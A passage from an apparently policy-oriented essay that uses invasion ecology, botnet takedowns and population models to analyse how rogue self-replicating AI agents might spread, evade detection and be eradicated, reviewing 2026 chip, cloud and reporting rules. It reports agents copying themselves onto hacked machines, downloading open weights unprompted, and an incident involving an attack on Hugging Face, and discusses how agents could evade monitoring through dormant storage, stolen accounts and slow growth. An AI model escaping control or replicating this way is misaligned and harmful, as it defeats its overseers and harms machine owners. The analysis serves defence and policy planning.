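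How long agents would have to wait depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

That gap is short given how quickly abilities are improving. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls than AISI's earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If the gap holds, an open-weight model with similar abilities could appear in the first half of 2027. Agents that can't survive today might survive then, but this extrapolates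 from a single estimate.

A better model might not stop a population from shrinking. The best open-weight model may need more GPUs than the agents have, and smaller ones are probably further behind. A new model might also refuse to continue the old one's work, as Qwen3.5-122B often did in Palisade's tests. Defenders can also use better models. In the example, if they raised weekly losses from 20% to 25%, the upgraded population would still shrink by 1% a week.

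### Whether software spreads too fast for long lags

The plant figures may have little bearing on software because agents can reproduce much faster than plants. Palisade's agents could reproduce in an hour or less. Even a population that doubled only once a day would grow from one unit to about 1,000 in ten days, so its inherent lag would hardly be noticeable.

Slow reproduction also seems to contribute to the longest lags in plants. In Robeck and colleagues' data, 63% of the species with lags of over 100 years were perennials and 37% were annuals, a larger share of perennials than they expected. For an annual plant, 40 years is about 40 generations. Agents that lasted 14 days each would go through 40 generations in about a year and a half. There is no evidence that lags scale with generation time, but because agents' generations could be so much shorter than plants', decades would be a poor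 guess for the length of their lags.

Although an agent can copy itself in less than an hour, it doesn't have to reproduce that fast. An agent that earns little more than its rent might need years to pay for a second unit. One without money could stop running and stay in cheap storage until conditions improved. Crooks's point about changes in the environment would then apply.

A stored agent can't restart itself, and while it waits, owners may delete its files, repair the flaws it relied on or cancel its accounts. A lag of decades therefore seems unlikely, but one of several months is plausible because better models and new flaws appear every few months. No one has observed any of these lags in a rogue population.

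### What a quiet period can show

How much a quiet period proves depends on the growth rate and on how large a population must be before people notice it. Growing from one unit to 1,000 takes about ten doublings:

| Doubling time | Time to reach 1,000 units |
|---|---|
| One day | 10 days |
| One week | 10 weeks |
| One month | 10 months |
| 21 months | 17.5 years |

If people could reliably notice a population of 1,000 units, six months without a detection would be good evidence that no population had started at the beginning of that period and doubled every week since. It would be almost no evidence against a population that doubled every 21 months, had reached its carrying capacity below that size, or existed only as stored copies. A quiet period after defenders shut down a population is also weak evidence that no survivors remain.

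Still, most small populations do not become invasions. Of 182 non-native woody species that had begun to spread in Berlin, Kowarik found that 16% had since died out, 53% survived without becoming established and 31% had established themselves. Crooks recommends assuming that any invader could cause harm, because long periods of steady behaviour predict the future poorly. For rogue agents, it would be more practical to re-estimate their growth whenever a better open-weight model or a major software flaw appears, or GPU prices fall sharply.

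With better detection, finding no rogue population would be stronger evidence that none exists. If people could notice 100 units instead of 1,000, they would discover a growing population about 3.3 doublings earlier. That would give them about three extra weeks if the population doubled every week, or more than three months if it doubled every month.

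## Eradication: when it succeeds and when it fails

Once people discover a population of rogue agents, they can try to remove it completely, stop it from spreading or keep its numbers low. Ecologists call these aims eradication, containment and suppression. *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests* (Bomford and O'Brien, 2020) defines eradication as the complete and permanent removal of a species from a defined area by a campaign with a fixed end date. Under this definition, a campaign without an end date is continuing control, even if its organisers call it eradication.

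A campaign against witchweed, a parasitic plant, reduced the infested area in the Carolinas from 162,000 hectares in the 1950s to about 2,800, according to *Turning the Tide* (Veitch and Clout, 2002). It cost more than $250 million and protected a lot of farmland, but the remaining plants could still spread if the work stopped.

### The conditions for success

Bomford and O'Brien list three conditions that eradication requires. People must remove animals faster than the population replaces them at every density, no new animals can arrive, and the campaign must be able to reach every animal that could breed. Three more conditions determine whether eradication is better than continuing control. People must be able to detect the animals when few are left, the benefits must justify the cost, and the campaign needs public and political support.

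The first condition is hard to meet because it must hold at every density. Animals that survive a cull have more food and often breed faster, while hunters take longer to find each one. On Raoul Island in New Zealand, which covers less than 30 square kilometres, a campaign against feral goats took 12 years. Survivors learned to avoid hunters and dogs, and the goats doubled their birth rate as the vegetation recovered. Finding and removing the last goat took 1,000 days of hunting.

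Agents that compete for hosts would recover in a similar way. In the earlier example with 10,000 hosts, raising the loss rate from 20% to 50% would reduce the population only from 8,000 to 5,000, because the survivors would find free hosts more often. Defenders would have to remove nearly every agent in each interval to eradicate the population by removal alone.

Reducing the number of hosts makes eradication easier because the surviving agents then multiply more slowly. Biologists did this at Cayucos, California, to eradicate an introduced worm that lived in the shells of abalone and other molluscs. They removed 1.6 million of the most susceptible hosts, which left too few for the worm to persist.

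In the same volume, the ecologist Daniel Simberloff adds that someone must be in charge and able to compel cooperation, because a few people can ruin a campaign. Northern pike reappeared in Lake Davis, California, after an apparently successful eradication, probably because someone put them back.

Bomford and O'Brien found no case of people eradicating a well-established introduced vertebrate from a continent. Simberloff is more optimistic, pointing out that people eliminated a malaria mosquito from 31,000 square kilometres of Brazil and smallpox from the whole world. The two positions are compatible because the mosquito and smallpox were unusually easy to reach. The mosquito lived almost entirely near buildings, and smallpox had no animal hosts.

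### How often eradication succeeds

Eradication has the best record on islands, because the sea keeps most newcomers out. *Eradications of vertebrate pests in Australia* (2020) counts at least 1,300 attempts to eradicate vertebrates on islands. In a larger 2022 review, Spatz and colleagues covered 1,550 attempts on 998 islands and found that 88% had succeeded. People choose islands where they expect to succeed, so the success rate for a randomly chosen invasion would be lower.

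The size of an infestation also affects whether eradication succeeds. In a chapter of the volume edited by Veitch and Clout, Rejmánek and Pitcairn analysed 53 weed infestations that California's agriculture department tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000. The department counted a weed as eradicated after three consecutive years without finding a plant.

| Initial area (hectares) | Eradicated | Ongoing | Average hours of work, eradicated | Average hours of work, ongoing |
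|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 13 | 2 | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 3 | 4 | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1 to 100 | 5 | 9 | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 | 0 | 4 | – | 42,751 |

Some of the ongoing projects may have succeeded later, so the table does not give final success rates. Even the three successes above 100 hectares support acting early, because in each one the plants needing treatment covered less than a hectare in total.

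Extra work or money did not make up for a late start. In every size class where any project succeeded, the ongoing projects had already taken more work on average than the completed ones. In a 2014 study of 672 programmes against insects and other arthropods in 91 countries, Tobin and colleagues similarly found that success depended on the size of the infested area and how easily people could detect the species, but not on the programme's cost.

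EPPO's *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (2012) summarises an analysis of 136 campaigns against 75 species of invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. The analysis tested whether success was related to how quickly people reacted, how far the species had spread, how well they understood its biology and whether they were working on an island. Only the extent of the infestation was clearly related to success. A quick reaction may therefore help mainly because the infestation is still small.

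Two campaigns described by Simberloff show how much it can matter to act before an invader spreads. In 1999, biologists found the Caribbean black-striped mussel in a 12.5-hectare bay in Darwin, Australia, within six months of its arrival. Within nine days, the authorities had closed the bay and treated it with bleach and copper sulphate. The treatment is thought to have killed everything living there, including all the mussels. A 14-year campaign against the imported fire ant in the south-eastern United States cost over $200 million and failed. The ants already occupied a huge area, and the campaign probably helped them by killing more of their natural enemies than of the ants.

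### When a species comes back

A species eradicated from one area can return from another. California claimed 27 successful insect eradications, but 15 were of the same species, the oriental fruit fly.

The New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals, is a more expensive example. Authorities released huge numbers of sterile males, so that wild females mated without producing young. They eliminated the fly first from Florida, then from the rest of the United States, Mexico and Central America, and kept releasing sterile flies in eastern Panama as a barrier against flies from South America. The campaign in the United States and Mexico alone cost US taxpayers $750 million.

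In 2023, cases in Panama rose sharply. The fly spread north through Central America and reached Mexico in November 2024, more than 30 years after that country eliminated it. The earlier campaign still saved ranchers decades of losses, but its success depended on a barrier that needed permanent upkeep.

### How long removal takes

In Crawley and Tanaka's equation for independent units, a population whose losses exceed its additions by 10% a day shrinks as

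N(t) = N(0)e^(−0.1t)

The expected number of units falls from 1,000 to one in about 69 days (ln(1,000)/0.1). Each tenfold reduction takes about 23 days, however many units are left.

Now suppose that two new units arrive from outside each day. The population stops shrinking when daily arrivals equal the net daily loss, which happens at

N = 2/0.1 = 20

| Day | Expected units, no arrivals | Expected units, two arrivals a day |
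|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 23 | 100 | 118 |
| 46 | 10 | 30 |
| 69 | 1 | 21 |
| 92 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 115 | 0.01 | 20 |

The two populations look much the same for the first three weeks. Both fall by almost 90%, so an observer might conclude that both were about to be eradicated. Doubling the net removal rate would reduce the second population to ten, but only stopping the arrivals could eradicate it.

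Even without arrivals, some units may remain when the expected number has fallen to one. If no unit added any others and each faced the same independent risk of removal, there would be a 63% chance that at least one remained on day 69. The chance of any survivor can't be higher than the expected number of survivors, so it would be at most 1% by day 115.

The 115-day estimate assumes the last units are as easy to remove as the first. If the net loss fell to 2% a day once ten units were left, reaching the same level of confidence would take about 390 days.

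### Why unauthorised copies can accumulate

Cadotte uses the same reasoning for agents that people have authorised to reproduce. Suppose that some of their copies escape, but monitoring removes these so quickly that each leaves only 0.9 successors on average. Every escaped lineage eventually dies out, but each escaped copy and its descendants still total ten agents on average over all generations (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). If two copies escape in each generation, about 20 unauthorised agents will therefore be present at any time.

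The number can also grow without limit if the authorised population keeps expanding. Suppose it starts at 100, grows by 10% per generation and produces one escape for every 50 agents:

| Generation | Authorised agents | Unauthorised agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 259 | 22 |
| 20 | 673 | 66 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 1,174 |

Monitoring is equally effective in every row. An evaluator who followed individual escaped lineages would see each one dwindle and could wrongly conclude that the problem was under control. To keep the total down, developers would have to reduce the escape rate as they deployed more agents, or remove escaped copies faster.

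Cadotte also proves that two controls that would each eliminate a population if kept in place can fail when defenders alternate between them. In an artificial example, one control stops agents on rented machines from starting new agents, but each agent on a hacked machine can still start two on rented machines before it is lost. The other control does the reverse. Either control, if kept in place, ends the population within two generations. If defenders switched between them at the wrong times, the population would double every generation, because each new group of agents would be on the type of machine that the current control did not cover. Using both controls at once would end it immediately.

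### What happened to botnets after takedowns

Botnets are the closest available test of eradication because, like rogue AI agents, they run on other people's machines. Defenders usually attack the channel that a botnet's operators use to send orders. This can make the infected machines useless to the operators without removing the software.

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. In early 2009 a group of companies and researchers took over the internet addresses its operators would have used to control it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, although the operators had abandoned the worm. National centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference.

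If Conficker peaked at about six million machines, its fall to one million over six years was a net loss of less than 0.1% a day. At that rate, reducing 1,000 units to one would take more than 20 years instead of 69 days. Owners had little reason to remove the worm quickly, since it no longer did them much obvious harm.

Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other malware, returned after a more thorough operation. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries seized its servers. They also distributed software that removed Emotet from infected machines that April. It reappeared that November with the help of another botnet, TrickBot. The operation had cleared the machines, but the code and some people able to use it remained.

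The operators of Rustock, a spam botnet, never rebuilt it after Microsoft and US authorities seized its control servers in March 2011. It did not spread by itself, so without them it gained no new machines.

| Botnet | Count before or soon after the takedown | Later count | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Millions of machines in 2009 | Nearly 1 million in 2015 | It never fully went away |
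| Emotet | 1.6 million computers infected from April 2020 to January 2021 | About 130,000 by March 2022 | Yes, after ten months |
| Rustock | About 1.6 million internet addresses in March 2011 | About 700,000 in June 2011 | No |

The counts are not directly comparable, because one computer can use several addresses and several computers can share one. But Rustock stopped being a threat while hundreds of thousands of machines still carried its software, so stopping a botnet's operators and cleaning its machines are separate tasks.

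Seizing control servers would be less effective against AI agents that run their own models. A computer in the Rustock botnet needed instructions from its operators, whereas a self-hosted agent can choose its next step without contacting anyone. Seizing a control server would stop such an agent only if the agent depended on that server, as the agents in the main Toronto worm experiment did.

### Applying the conditions to AI agents

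How well the conditions for eradication hold depends mainly on where the agents' model runs.

| Condition | Agents that call a company's model | Agents with their own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Removal outpaces additions | The company can close many accounts at once | The owner or host of each machine has to act |
| People can reach every unit | Yes, if all the agents use companies that cooperate | Only if people can identify every machine and someone has authority over it |
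| People can detect survivors | The company can compare requests from all its customers | Each owner sees only signs on their own machines |
| No new units arrive | The company must keep stolen and new accounts out of the agents' hands | Public weights remain available for new introductions |

The case in the first column is closer to that of the black-striped mussel, which was confined to a closed bay. But if some agents moved to another provider or to an open-weight model before the company acted, the shutdown would miss them. The company might also struggle to tell rogue agents from legitimate ones, and closing too many accounts would harm innocent customers.

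Reinvasion is the hardest problem in eradicating agents that use open-weight models. In some of Air and colleagues' experiments, agents downloaded the model from a public website instead of copying it from their own machine, without anyone suggesting it. Deleting every rogue copy would therefore leave the source of new ones in place. Taking the weights off public websites would not remove copies that people had already downloaded, and anyone who had one could deliberately start a new population, much as somebody probably restocked Lake Davis with pike.

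Other sources of new units would each need their own remedy. Cancelling a stolen key, for example, would do nothing about stolen weights.

The ability to move long distances could matter as much as fast reproduction. Bomford and O'Brien cite the ecologist Michael Usher's comparison of campaigns in Britain. People eradicated muskrats and coypus, which breed quickly but travel little. The campaign against mink, which breed more slowly but travel much further, failed. Agents can reach a machine on another continent as easily as one in the next room, as Palisade's four-machine chain did, so by this comparison they are more like mink. The analogy is no basis for estimating how much harder they would be to eradicate.

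A self-hosted population might also occupy machines in dozens of countries, and no single government could order all the owners to act. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants found that they needed to establish who or what was behind the attack before they could decide on an international response. If governments disagreed about this, the agents could keep spreading in the meantime.

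Cooperation among agents could make eradication easier. If a population depended on agents working together to add units, it would tend to shrink once defenders pushed it below its critical size, so defenders might not need to find every unit. But survivors could also try to add units independently, and a single agent can restart a population if conditions favour growth.

### Detection and the speed of replication

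Air and colleagues argue that agents could spread faster than people could respond, because one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. The ten-day figure comes from a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. The company's 2025 report gave a median of 11 days overall, but 26 days when an outsider told the victim about the intrusion.

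The comparison is less decisive because a replication time doesn't include the search for a suitable target. If Qwen3.6-27B could make one attempt an hour with the 33% success rate from Palisade's tests, and no copies were lost, one copy would become about 1,000 in 21 hours, long before most owners noticed anything. If only one machine in 100 were suitable, the same growth would take about 86 days, and there would be about two copies after ten days.

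Detecting one unit early could also help people find the others. An owner who reported the weakness that let an agent in would warn everyone else who had it, and the agent's files might show where it had sent copies. But Air and colleagues found that agents varied in how they transferred the model and set up each copy, so a search for traces like those on the first machine could miss other copies.

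Near the end of a campaign, defenders would have to decide whether any agents remained. Landcare Research's *Start and stop rules in pest eradication* discusses this problem for pests that may have survived aerial poisoning. Finding a survivor in one place does not show whether there are others elsewhere, and searching the whole area is expensive. Managers therefore usually wait until any survivors have multiplied enough to be obvious, then repeat the operation.

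Waiting would be riskier with agents, since they could spread beyond the area defenders had searched. A thorough search could provide more certainty. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some agents have survived, and that a search would find evidence of any survivors 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of survivors falls to about 5%. A second, independent search that finds nothing lowers it to about 1%.

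Repeating a search does not help if it misses the same things each time. Monitoring for unusual GPU use, for example, would never reveal an agent that existed only as stored files. California's three-year rule for weeds allows time for late seeds to sprout, but nobody knows how long a comparable waiting period for agents should be.

### Drastic global measures

If ordinary removal failed, governments might consider disabling the infrastructure that agents need. Vermeer assesses two ways to do this, electromagnetic pulses and an internet shutdown, which the United States could in theory carry out quickly and alone in a global catastrophe. Vermeer also assesses software that would compete with a rogue AI or hunt it down.

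The first option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space to create pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that roughly 50 to 100 detonations would cover the contiguous United States at more than 75% of peak strength, and about 150 would cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, the effect on computers is highly uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse about tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection.

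The pulses could also cripple the power grid and communications that people would need to respond. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that pulses may not be a viable option, because the conditions for success are so unlikely to all be met at once.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but could still disrupt hospitals, banks, power systems and emergency services. There is no central switch. Vermeer examines three approaches:

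| Approach | Main obstacle | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the largest networks from directing traffic | Most of them are probably based outside the United States | Traffic on smaller and private networks |
| Shut down the top level of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Twelve organisations run it, three of them outside the United States | Connections that use the numerical addresses directly |
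| Physically disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | There are more than 1,500 exchange points and over 600 active or planned cables | Private links, satellites and connections within countries |

Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer doubts that anyone could cut off the whole internet. All three approaches would at best contain a rogue AI. People would still have to remove it from each machine and coordinate that work without the internet.

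A network shutdown would stop agents that call a company's model if it cut their connection to that model. Self-hosted agents could keep running and wait for the connection to return, although they would have trouble reaching new machines in the meantime. A shutdown would therefore help least against self-hosted agents, which are also the hardest to remove by other means.

Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data centre, but notes that they would probably be better wherever people could identify specific targets. He also recommends that governments agree on a response before a crisis, so that they could act together locally instead of relying on one country to disrupt infrastructure worldwide.

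## Which intervention points matter most

Eradication works best against small, contained populations, so a lot depends on what people do earlier. Their options act on different quantities in the population equations:

| Measure | Quantity it changes | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Containing agents and guarding weights | Introductions | AI developers |
| Patching machines and checking accounts | Chance of success (q or p) | Machine owners, hosting companies |
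| Limiting who can obtain hardware | Usable hosts (H) | Governments, chip makers |
| Controlling payments | Income (y) | Banks, freelance platforms |
| Detecting and shutting down units | Loss rate (μ) | Machine owners, hosting and model companies |
| Delaying each attempt | Duration of an attempt (τ), and so the loss rate | Hosting and model companies |
| Limiting how many agents run together | Starting population (N) | AI developers |

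### Equal changes with unequal effects

Suppose each measure halves or doubles the quantity it acts on. The next table applies these changes to two populations of independent units. Each unit leaves 1.2 successors over its lifetime in the weak population and five in the strong one. Both populations have ten introductions and 10,000 hosts.

| Change | Weak population: chance that at least one introduction establishes | Strong population: size at which it settles |
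|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 8,000 |
| Half as many introductions | 85% | 8,000 |
| Half the chance of success | 0% | 6,000 |
| Twice the loss rate | 0% | 6,000 |
| Half the hosts closed, agents keep trying them | 0% | 3,000 |
| Half the hosts closed, agents avoid them | 98% | 4,000 |

Any change that pushes the number of successors below one is decisive against the weak population, but halving introductions achieves little. None of these changes is enough against the strong population, because at least one introduction would almost certainly establish in every row. Closing hosts reduces the strong population's final size more than doubling the losses does.

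Prevention would have to be nearly perfect against the strong population, because a single introduction leads to an established population about 99% of the time. To keep the chance of establishment below 5% a year, developers could allow only about one introduction every 20 years. But complete prevention is the only measure that works no matter how capable the agents are.

Payment controls affect agents that pay for the machines they run on, but not agents on hacked machines. In the earlier example, each unit earned $1,800 a month and needed $1,650 for the population to grow while losing 10% of its members a month. Cutting each unit's income by a little over 8% would therefore stop the growth.

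These calculations compare how much effect each intervention would have, without accounting for its cost. Nobody has estimated what it would cost to halve the number of escapes or to double the rate at which owners find intruders.

### Critical size and the uncertainty in β

If agents cooperate, changes in the loss rate can have much larger effects. In Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, doubling the loss rate raises the critical population size from about 463 to about 1.7 million. Improving the agents so that a group of 16 succeeds in 15% of attempts instead of 10% lowers it from about 463 to about 90. With both changes, the critical size would be about 336,000.

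The size of these effects depends on β, which measures how much a group gains from extra members. The first and third rows below use the ends of the range that Crawley and Tanaka fitted to a benchmark for exploiting software flaws. The last row uses their lowest value for web searches.

| β | Critical size | With losses doubled | With 16 agents succeeding 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1,780 | 177 million | 181 |
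| 0.035 | 463 | 1.7 million | 90 |
| 0.069 | 88 | 5,700 | 39 |
| 0.113 | 45 | 580 | 27 |

Doubling the losses multiplies the critical size by about 100,000 in the first row and by about 65 in the third. For a company running 10,000 agents, this is the difference between being far below the threshold and being above it. Each β comes from only three data points, and none of the tasks involved replication, so the calculation supports the direction of these effects but can't be used as a forecast. Within the model, higher losses always raise the threshold and better agents always lower it.

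In this example, the success rate of 16 agents would have to rise from 10% to 32.5% to cancel a doubling of the loss rate, whatever the value of β.

The model can also understate the effect of measures that reduce success. Halving the success rate of 16 agents to 5% raises the critical size only to about 2,170, because under the formula larger groups make up most of the difference. But if patching halved the success rate of groups of every size, it would have the same effect as doubling the losses, and the critical size would again be 1.7 million. Which case is more realistic depends on whether a large group can find a way around the patch, which no experiment has tested.

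### Why delay raises losses

An agent can be shut down while it is trying to add another, so the longer an attempt takes, the more agents are lost during it. If owners find and shut down half of all agents within ten days, about 7% are lost during a one-day attempt, 13% during a two-day attempt and 38% during a week-long attempt. When each success adds one agent, the population grows only if the success rate exceeds the percentage lost.

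In the cooperative example, 20% of units disappear in each interval. If attempts took twice as long, the survivors would face the same risk again, so total losses per attempt would be 36%. The critical size would rise from 463 to about 270,000, even if defenders got no better at finding agents.

A hosting company could impose such a delay by making new customers wait a day before using a GPU. A lawful customer would wait once, while a population of agents that rents its compute would wait for every new account. The effect would be smaller if agents could make many attempts at once, and agents with stolen, established accounts would avoid the delay.

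### Evidence from biology on acting early

Biologists generally favour prevention over later control, and some of their evidence is economic. In *An ounce of prevention or a pound of cure* (2002), Leung, Lodge and colleagues modelled zebra mussels, which clog the water pipes of power plants. They calculated that society could benefit from spending up to $324,000 a year to keep the mussels out of a single lake with a power plant. In 2001, the US Fish and Wildlife Service spent $825,000 managing all aquatic invaders in all US lakes.

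Actual spending follows the opposite pattern. In *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide*, Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues (2022) found that recorded spending since 1960 was $2.8 billion before invasions and $72.7 billion after them. Recorded damage was about $1.1 trillion.

In 2010, the Australian state of Victoria published widely copied estimates of the return on each dollar spent on invasive species: $100 for prevention, $25 for eradication, $5 to $10 for containment and $1 to $5 for long-term protection of valuable sites. The figures were only indicative and are hard to verify.

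The spending totals leave out unrecorded costs and don't measure whether the spending worked. Estimating the benefits of prevention requires estimating what would have happened without it. Inspectors also have to screen many species that would never have become pests, for as long as trade continues. A study that counts only the cost of keeping out one notorious invader will therefore underestimate the cost of prevention.

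The evidence for a quick response is more direct. The California weed projects described earlier succeeded more often, and with far less work, when the infestation was small. Long-term control can still be worthwhile when prevention and a quick response have both failed, as the decades of benefit from the screwworm campaign show.

The biological case for prevention applies mainly to AI agents that run on closed-weight models. Only a small number of companies hold those weights, so there are few places to guard, as with a pest that can enter a country only through a few ports, whereas open weights can't be guarded this way.

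### The main measures in late 2026

None of the measures that governments and companies are considering reaches every kind of agent.

| Measure | Agents it reaches | Agents it misses | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Those that rent GPUs | Those on hacked machines or in stolen accounts | Paperwork, delay and less privacy |
| Export limits and chip tracking | Those on smuggled chips | Those on chips that are where they should be | Licences and audits, or location signals |
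| Registration of GPU clusters | Those whose model needs more than 16 H100s | Those that need only a few GPUs | Monitoring of anyone with a larger cluster |
| Revoking model access | Those that call a company's model | Those with their own weights | Wrongly closed accounts |
| Incident reporting | None directly, but it helps people find both types | Those that nobody has noticed | Staff time and exposure of weaknesses |
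| Halting a laboratory's systems | Those on the laboratory's machines | Those already running elsewhere | Interrupted work |

#### Identity checks

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The consultation closed that April, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, still lists the government as processing the responses. Another tracker, AGORA, also describes the "know your customer" (KYC) rule as proposed in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, though that entry relies on a copy from March 2025.

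Cloud companies opposed the plan. They argued that the checks would be very expensive and that sophisticated actors could pass them with false identities, The Record reported. Microsoft asked the government to remove "burdensome and ineffective" demands for data, according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024). In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology think tank ITIF supported the aim but expected the proposals to be ineffective.

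The companies had a financial interest in a weaker rule, but they were right that some intruders would get through. Even an unreliable check can be useful against a population of agents, though. If it made half of all rental attempts fail, each renting unit would leave half as many successors. In AISI's 2025 tests, agents failed the kind of check that banks use, although newer models may do better. Stolen accounts are a more serious gap, because their real owners have already passed the check.

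US law now includes a narrower form of identity check. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, one condition for exporting certain chips to China is that the recipient must have rigorous identity procedures to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

#### Export law and chip tracking

In November 2026 the US government extended its chip controls to remote access. The rule is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

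The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will use their chips to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's parent is headquartered in one of those places. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H100 scores 15,840, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. Linked data centres count together towards the threshold.

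The licence requirement would do little about rogue agents directly. If each H100 served six agents, about 4,500 agents could run below the threshold. Agents also have no headquarters, so a population that rented GPUs in a German company's name would not trigger the requirement at any size.

The rule may help indirectly, because it could expose a customer that doesn't exist. Derek Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes a passage that requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including who owns them. The rule also burdens lawful businesses considerably, because it adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In March the government dropped an even broader draft that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to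 Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

Congress is considering whether to require chip tracking as well. The Chip Security Act would require the government to choose a way to verify where exported chips are, such as inspections, statements from companies or a signal from the chip itself. In mid-November it was one of three chip bills that might become part of the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this. The company already sells a tool that lets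 customers monitor chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March for giving the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and for allowing periodic inspections, which an owner could prepare for by moving chips in advance. Rehman has no legal training, but both points follow from the text she quotes. That text also covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would exclude chips that never left the United States.

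Research on chip tracking also focuses on smuggling. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, assesses location checks as a way to enforce export controls. A location check can show that a server is in Frankfurt, but not whether an intruder is running an agent on it.

#### Registration of GPU clusters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, has proposed much stricter limits. Under its draft international agreement, owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and a coalition of countries would monitor what the cluster ran. The US threshold for remote access is about 47 times higher, although it serves a different purpose.

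MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) defines chips as part of one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. An evader could still hide many small groups of chips and deny that they were connected. To make this harder, MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s. It estimates that this change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier model and requires five times as many sites. Inspections and whistleblowers would provide further chances to find the sites.

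MIRI designed the memory limit with training in mind, but it matters at least as much for running large models. Epoch AI estimates that an H20 chip has only 0.15 times the computing power of an H100, but it has 96 gigabytes of memory. The original definition would have allowed about 106 H20s without registration, enough to hold the 10-trillion-weight model in the earlier example. The new definition allows 13, far too few to hold that model.

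Small agents would escape both versions. About ten copies of Qwen3.5-122B would fit within 1,280 gigabytes, and a population could occupy any number of separate servers as long as each server ran its own model. Registration would therefore limit the capability of rogue agents more than their number.

The threshold of sixteen H100s, which cost about $400,000, is low enough that many universities and small companies would have to register, though people with a few gaming cards would not. MIRI intended the limit to be high enough that ordinary individuals would never cross it by accident. The agreement is still a proposal and would need the United States and China to lead it.

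#### Revoking access to models

The faster a model company closes stolen accounts, the fewer agents those accounts can support. The main drawback is that it will close some innocent accounts by mistake. Suppose that rogue agents use 100 of a company's million accounts, and that a test flags 90% of these but also flags 0.1% of the others. The company would close 90 rogue accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones. It could review flagged accounts by hand first, but the agents would keep running in the meantime. Temporary spending limits would be a compromise, since they slow growth without completely cutting off innocent customers.

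#### Incident reporting

Existing reporting deadlines suit slow incidents. The European Union's NIS2 directive requires cloud and data-centre companies to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to report serious security breaches within five days, including cases where a model copies its own weights out.

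Whether five days is too long depends on how quickly agents find suitable machines. In the earlier estimate, with one suitable machine in 100, the population doubled about every nine days, so it would grow by about half before the deadline. If every machine were suitable, the population would pass 1,000 units within a day. A report to a regulator helps other owners only if the regulator passes the warning on.

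Companies may be reluctant to report because reporting reveals their weaknesses to customers and attackers. Confidential reports would limit this exposure, but they would give other owners less information.

#### Halting a laboratory's own systems

A laboratory can stop all the agents on its own machines by cutting off their computing power, whether or not the agents cooperate. This is one of the few measures that could remove an entire population at once, but only before any agents have moved elsewhere.

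The OpenAI incident suggests that noticing a problem may take longer than stopping it. The attack on Hugging Face came three days after the creation of the message board, so if someone had discovered the board in the first two days, even a halt that took several hours could have prevented the attack. Many runs ended a day after the attack, but the reason is unexplained, so this is not evidence that a halt works on demand.

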